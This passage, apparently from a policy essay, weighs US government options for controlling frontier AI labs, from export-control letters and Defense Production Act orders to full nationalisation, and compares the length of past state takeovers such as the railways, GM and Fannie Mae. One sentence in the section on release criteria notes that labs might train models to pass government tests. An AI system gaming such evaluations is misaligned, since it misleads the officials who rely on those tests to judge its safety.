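The high scenario is the hard nationalisation of one small company with one dangerous technique. The government could probably buy a start-up for a tiny fraction of what OpenAI or Anthropic would cost. Because the government wants to suppress the technique, it also does not need the staff to keep inventing. The scenario shows when a state might sensibly buy an AI company outright, but it is little help in judging whether the state would buy a frontier lab.

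### Is soft control enough?

Cheng and Katzke regard total nationalisation as a last resort. They think it would remove the competition that helped put America ahead, wipe out shareholder value and face huge legal and political resistance. They also expect combinations of milder measures to satisfy the government's security concerns in nearly every case. The sceptical reader who replied to them doubted that such obstacles would stop a government alarmed about superintelligence.

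Cheng replied that control does not require ownership, and that officials would need time to become so alarmed. Policymakers concentrate on present threats, while AI safety researchers think about superintelligence, and he suggested that closing this gap might take three to five years. In the meantime officials would try many of the milder measures, and the results would probably determine whether they moved to full nationalisation. He therefore accepted that the process might end there.

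This reply assumes that AI progress will leave several years for experiments. The Cairo Review contributor thought in mid-2026 that models able to improve themselves without human help might be less than a year away. If he is right, officials may have to choose policies before they know which ones work.

However, urgency doesn't clearly favour a government takeover. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* dismisses nationalising the labs as too clumsy and difficult, particularly if AGI is close, and points out that governments also have informal power. Nationalisation would involve passing an act of Congress and settling a dispute over trillions of dollars, which would take far longer than sending a letter from the commerce secretary.

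The sceptical reader's argument also leaves open what an alarmed government would want. Greater alarm makes drastic action more likely, but not necessarily ownership. A government that wanted nobody to build superintelligence could ban it, as Sanders and Casar propose, and would have no use for a working lab. One that mainly feared foreign spies and criminals could restrict access. A government would gain most from taking command if it wanted to build superintelligence itself and the companies would not cooperate.

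Cheng and Katzke's view would be stronger if Congress gave officials the power to block dangerous models and a lab obeyed even when a block cost it billions. It would also be stronger if private labs, with help from security agencies, withstood a serious foreign attempt to steal their weights.

The reader's view would gain support if a lab hid a training run or defied a binding order, or if a foreign state stole the weights of a lab that had met every security requirement. A vote in Congress to fund a purchase or to restore the president's lapsed power to requisition property would be an even clearer sign.

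The evidence up to early December 2026 favours Cheng and Katzke. On the day the letter on Fable 5 arrived, Anthropic announced that it would comply. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after only a request. But a lab could expect these restrictions to end, and nobody has yet tried soft control on a lab that thought complying would ruin it.

### A worked example

Suppose that in early 2027 a lab tells the government that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks with little human help. The lab wants to sell a version with safeguards. Officials want to delay the sale, and some also want the full model for operations against foreign networks.

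| When | Measure | Decisions that move to the state | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | Tests under the June 2026 order | None | Voluntary cooperation |
| First week | Request to supply only approved partners | None in law, though the lab may feel unable to refuse | Informal pressure |
| First week | Export-control letter | Release, while the letter is in force | Soft |
| First months | Contract for a classified version | Use of that version only | Procurement |
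| First months | New law that lets officials block models at their own discretion | Training and release | Soft |
| After a refusal | Priority order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) | Whether the lab can refuse the order | Soft |
| After a refusal | Government administrator in charge of weights and data centres | Weights, compute, training and release; the lab cannot withdraw | Hard |
| Later | Purchase of the company | Ownership and employment | Hard |

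In the first week, officials can act only with the lab's consent or under existing law. The National Security Agency could test the model, and the White House could ask the lab to limit its customers. OpenAI agreed to such a request in June 2026 but said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). If the lab refused, an export-control letter could stop most sales within hours, although its legal basis would be as doubtful as it was for Fable 5. Officials could also approach the cloud company that hosts the model.

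The most urgent work over the next few months would be repairing the software that the model can break into. Competing labs and software companies could use a voluntary agreement under the DPA to share what they found. Meanwhile, the government could pay the lab for a classified version of the model and for better security.

Congress would also have time to legislate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. His suggestions, as listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), include the authority to block unsafe models, independent tests, a risk assessment before a lab trains a model or uses it internally, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a powerful model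 to develop its successor. The law assumed in the table leaves the decision to officials instead of tying it to published conditions.

The response to a refusal should depend on what the lab refuses to do. If it refuses to stop selling the model, a valid ban with criminal penalties can stop the sales without the government taking over the lab. If it refuses to provide the model for attacks on foreign networks, a ban is useless because it can't make the lab provide anything. Officials could instead hire a competitor, exclude the lab from government work or issue a priority order. These measures would put the lab under heavy pressure, but it would still run its own business.

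Nationalisation turns from soft to hard when a government administrator takes charge of the weights and data centres and decides what the lab trains. Until then, the lab could decide anything that officials had not specifically forbidden or ordered. After that, officials would also decide questions nobody had foreseen. The shareholders might keep every share, as the railway owners did in 1917, and the researchers might keep the same employer. Buying the company afterwards would compensate the owners but would hardly change who controlled the lab. A president would almost certainly need an act of Congress to take control in this way.

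### How long past takeovers lasted

Even a brief restriction can leave the government with some influence after it ends. Fable 5 went back on sale after 18 days. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. It is unclear how firmly this binds Anthropic, but the government kept at least an informal role in later releases.

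Formal takeovers have lasted much longer, and their length has varied widely.

| What the state controlled | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | December 1917 | March 1920 | 2 years and 2 months |
| General Motors shares | July 2009 | December 2013 | 4 years and 5 months |
| Conrail | April 1976 | March 1987 | 11 years |
| Ownership of all fissile material | August 1946 | August 1964 | 18 years |
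| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | September 2008 | None by early December 2026 | More than 18 years |

The government returned the railways quickly because Congress had set a time limit in advance. The law of March 1918 allowed federal control to continue for at most 21 months after the formal conclusion of peace. William McAdoo, who ran the railways for the government, wanted to extend control for five years so that he could test it properly in peacetime. The limit meant he needed Congress to agree, and it declined.

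The government had never wanted to keep General Motors, though no law required it to sell by a certain date. After the carmaker returned to the stock market in November 2010, the Treasury could sell its shares in stages at a known price. In December 2012 it announced that it would sell the rest within 12 to 15 months, and it finished on time. It accepted a loss to do so, which a government that needed money or control more might not have done.

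The government has had no deadline for selling Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and selling them has not been easy. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review* reports that in October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to address their ownership "next year or the year after", and said that doing so must not raise mortgage rates relative to government bonds. A month later, *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae* (Pascus, 2026) described the collapse of the effort to free the two companies from government oversight.

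Part of the obstacle is the Treasury's own claim on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which grows every quarter. The investor Michael Burry puts it at about $388 billion, according to Financial Express' *Michael Burry shifts Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac bets* (2026). Since 2019 the companies have been able to keep more of their profits, but the claim rises with their net worth, so they cannot eliminate it through earnings alone. Burry thinks converting the claim into ordinary shares would dilute existing shareholders by at least 90%. He has money at stake, having sold his ordinary shares and bought preferred shares that he expects to do better.

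A government could find it hard to give up a frontier lab for similar reasons. If the Treasury paid for the lab's chips and recorded the money as a growing debt owed by the lab, private investors would have little reason to return. If the armed forces also came to rely on the lab's models, officials could always argue that a sale would endanger national security, just as they now worry about mortgage rates.

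### Terms that make control reversible

If government control has an expiry date, anyone who wants to extend it has to ask. Wartime railways could run for two years under one set of rules, but labs release new models every few months, so an emergency power over AI would need a much shorter term. The deadline would mean little if the president could renew the power alone. Even a vote in Congress can become routine, and Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act many times since 1950.

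A separate fund for shares would also help limit control. Sam Altman has suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Because a public fund might hold the shares for decades, the safeguard would have to be passive terms like those Kalash proposes, not a quick sale. A passive 5% stake would hardly need an exit plan like the one for General Motors, which was necessary because the government held a majority.

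Courts can reverse a takeover if they act early. In 1952, the steel companies got their mills back within two months. Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac waited until July 2026 for an appeals court to uphold an award of about $812 million over a change the government made in 2012, and the companies remained in conservatorship.

The order matters even more for AI, because a court can lift a ban on a model but cannot reliably undo the copying of its weights. A law could therefore let officials stop a model immediately in an emergency but require a judge's approval before they copied it. If the state needed to run the model, it could do so at the lab's site under joint supervision. Military users would dislike this because the company could see or interrupt their work.

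With written release criteria, a lab would know how to get a restriction lifted. Lutnick said the Commerce Department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" Fable 5, but the government had no published standard that Anthropic or its competitors could use to predict its decision. The criteria could specify what a model must not be able to do, who runs the tests, and how soon a restriction ends after the model passes. Labs might train their models to pass the tests, but officials could reduce that risk by publishing the required result and keeping the test questions secret.

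These terms work only on control that is written down. British ministers could release the housing associations, and Trump could end Biden's reporting duty, because a law or an order set out those powers. No one can repeal an unwritten expectation, such as early access to new models, or let it expire. To make that kind of control reversible, Congress would first have to turn it into a legal power, which would strengthen it while the law lasted.
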